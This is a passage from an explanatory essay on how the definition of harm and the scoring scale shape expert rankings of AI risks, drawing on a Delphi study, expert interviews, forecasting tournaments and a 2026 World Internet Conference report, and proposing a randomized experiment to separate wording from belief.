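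The clearest effect of a definition in the study concerns the welfare of AI systems, which was one of the 24 risks. Some researchers think future systems might be capable of suffering. None of the ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI system, so the researchers asked experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. The risk got a low rating. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the rating as a judgement that the subject is unimportant. The definition of harm decided the rank in this case, and the researchers noticed only because experts could explain their answers in writing.

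Applying the scale to the three invented risks gives yet another result. The hospital cyberattack kills 100 people and the outbreak kills 100,000, but both fall into the second-highest level, "severe", which runs up to a million deaths. Rights violations that affect thousands of people are "substantial", one level lower, so a cautious expert might put the hiring tools there. If each risk counts as negligible when it doesn't happen, the average scores are:

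- hiring tools: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8
- cyberattack: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6
- outbreak: 0.001 × 4 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.003

The outbreak has the highest expected deaths but a very low average score, because five levels can't reflect that it would kill a thousand times as many people as the cyberattack. Such scales are still useful, since experts could hardly have rated 24 risks without one. But a panel that uses average scores should check whether a different scale would change the order of its main risks. The Delphi study's data are public, so others can run this check on them.

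### Experts who disagree about the same question

The Delphi study also supports the view that experts differ on facts. Everyone who rated a risk saw the same definition and scale, yet many disagreed sharply about the probability of a catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misalignment and power centralisation, than about those with some history, such as cybercrime. If wording were the main cause of the disagreement, track record would not obviously matter.

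Saeri and colleagues also draw a distinction that the third view tends to miss. They regard disagreement about who is exposed to a risk as largely factual, so better evidence could in principle settle it, but disagreement about who is responsible for dealing with a risk as largely about values. For example, experts could agree on exactly how a fault spreads between AI agents and still disagree about whether the company that rented out the computers should be held responsible.

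McLean's interviews with 17 AI safety experts, from 2023 and early 2024, contain both kinds of disagreement. McLean defined human-level AI for them as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person. Given that definition, they disagreed about the technology. Seven said the first such system would be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Four thought a very rapid jump in capabilities was likely once AI could do AI research, and one thought it unlikely.

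Some interviewees rejected the definition and answered a question they preferred. McLean acknowledges that people were often answering subtly different questions. Most took "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which doesn't require extinction, though some talked about an AI takeover and others about permanent damage to society. An expert who gives a 20% chance of permanent damage and one who gives a 5% chance of a takeover may not disagree. AI has changed a great deal since the interviews, so they are better evidence of how experts handle definitions than of what experts believe now.

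Comparisons between surveys have the same problem. McLean cites three larger polls on when human-level AI would arrive. The median date was 2047 in a survey by the research group AI Impacts, and 2031 and 2032 on two forecasting sites. Different people answered each poll, so the 16-year gap between the earliest and latest dates could come from the wording, the respondents or both.

According to Saeri and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths, while their own study set the threshold at one million. They report that forecasts from such tournaments for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, whereas their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe in about the same period. The much lower threshold must explain some of this difference. But many of the tournament's participants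 were forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than such forecasters do. Specialists who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than other specialists.

Most earlier surveys can't show whether the definition affects how risks are ranked, because they mainly assessed the danger from AI as a whole, according to Saeri and colleagues. Their examples include the AI Impacts surveys and the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views of AI risk worked through their disagreements. A different definition might make respondents more or less worried about AI, but it could not move bias above cyberattacks if nobody asked about the two separately.

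### A different list a year later

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) set different priorities from the Delphi study. A writing group based mainly at Chinese institutions drafted it, with contributions from companies, universities and research groups in several countries. It sorts risks into five areas and identifies three as the most pressing: misuse and crime, the reliability of information, and failures in critical systems such as healthcare and energy. One of the other two areas covers effects on jobs, education and people's judgement, and the other covers catastrophic and existential risks.

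Cyberattacks and false information rank high on both lists. Dangerous capabilities tied for first place in the Delphi study, but the World Internet Conference puts their spread in the catastrophic area, which it says needs "forward-looking assessment" because the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are poorly understood.

Differences in who took part can't fully explain why the two lists differ, because at least four people took part in both projects. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, co-led the programme behind the conference's report. There is no evidence that he or the other three agreed with either list, but someone could agree with both. The writing group asked which risks were already causing widespread harm, while the Delphi experts estimated how much harm could occur over the next five years.

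The writing group's evidence also favours harms that have already happened. The group cites an OECD monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards, with about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. It warns that more records do not necessarily mean more incidents. Such a count also treats a deepfake scam and a fatal accident as one record each and, like the incident reports on the hospital dosing system, would probably miss a rare catastrophe such as the invented outbreak.

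The conference's report supports the defenders of narrow scopes, who see them as a division of labour. It leaves out military uses of AI because they fall outside its focus, but calls them an important part of AI safety governance. It also matches risks to responses instead of setting a single order of priority. Urgent but fairly local harms call for quick containment, slow ones for long-term monitoring, and severe and irreversible ones for tests before release. Under that scheme, a hospital could report scams to the police while a laboratory tested a model for weapons knowledge, without anyone having to decide which mattered more.

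This works as long as somebody is responsible for each response. In the Delphi study, experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies a high level of responsibility for nearly all 24 risks. That leaves a few organisations with most of the work, so they would still have to choose between risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, it can end up belonging to none of them. The UN panel also excludes military uses, so readers can't assume that one panel covers what the other leaves out.

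### An experiment that could separate wording from belief

None of these studies randomly assigned different definitions to similar experts. Saeri and colleagues showed every expert the same definitions, so their results can't show whether other definitions would have changed the ranking. Panels that use different definitions usually also differ in their members, evidence and instructions. A fairly simple experiment with random assignment could separate the effect of the definitions from these other differences.

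Suppose researchers recruit 300 engineers, lawyers, social scientists and alignment researchers and give them the same list of risks and the same evidence. Before seeing any definition of harm, each expert estimates how likely each risk is and what deaths, injuries, financial losses and rights violations it would cause. Within each profession, the researchers then randomly assign each expert one of three definitions of harm: injury or damage; the violation of a protected interest; or any adverse effect, with more weight on people who are already badly off. Finally, all the experts rank the risks from most to least serious.

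The researchers could compare any two rankings by counting the pairs of risks that the experts put in opposite order. Suppose two experts with the same definition disagree, on average, about 80 of the 276 pairs in a list of 24 risks. If experts with different definitions also disagree about 80, the wording has made no measurable difference, and beliefs or personal values must explain the disagreement. If they disagree about 140, the definition has changed the ranking substantially. The first round of estimates would then help separate beliefs from values. If experts who gave similar estimates also produce similar rankings, the disagreement is mostly about facts.

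To test the division-of-labour view, the researchers could ask half of each group which risk is most serious and the other half which risk their own panel should work on first. If the definition affects only answers to the second question, experts are using it to decide who should handle a risk. If it also affects answers to the first, the effect would be hard to describe as only a division of labour.

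Some experts would ignore the definition they were given, as McLean's interviewees did. The researchers could check for this by asking each expert to classify a few cases, such as a patient who never finds out that a hospital passed on her medical questions. They would also need a shorter list of risks. If only the 34 experts on environmental harm rated that risk, 11 or 12 would be given each definition, too few to show anything but a very large effect. With eight risks there would be only 28 pairs to compare, but every participant could study the evidence on all eight.

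The experiment would not show how a definition affects which risks experts propose, because the researchers would have written the list themselves. On a real panel, members who take harm to mean injury might never propose hiring tools as a subject. To measure that effect, the researchers would have to give another group of experts only a definition and ask them to write their own list of risks.
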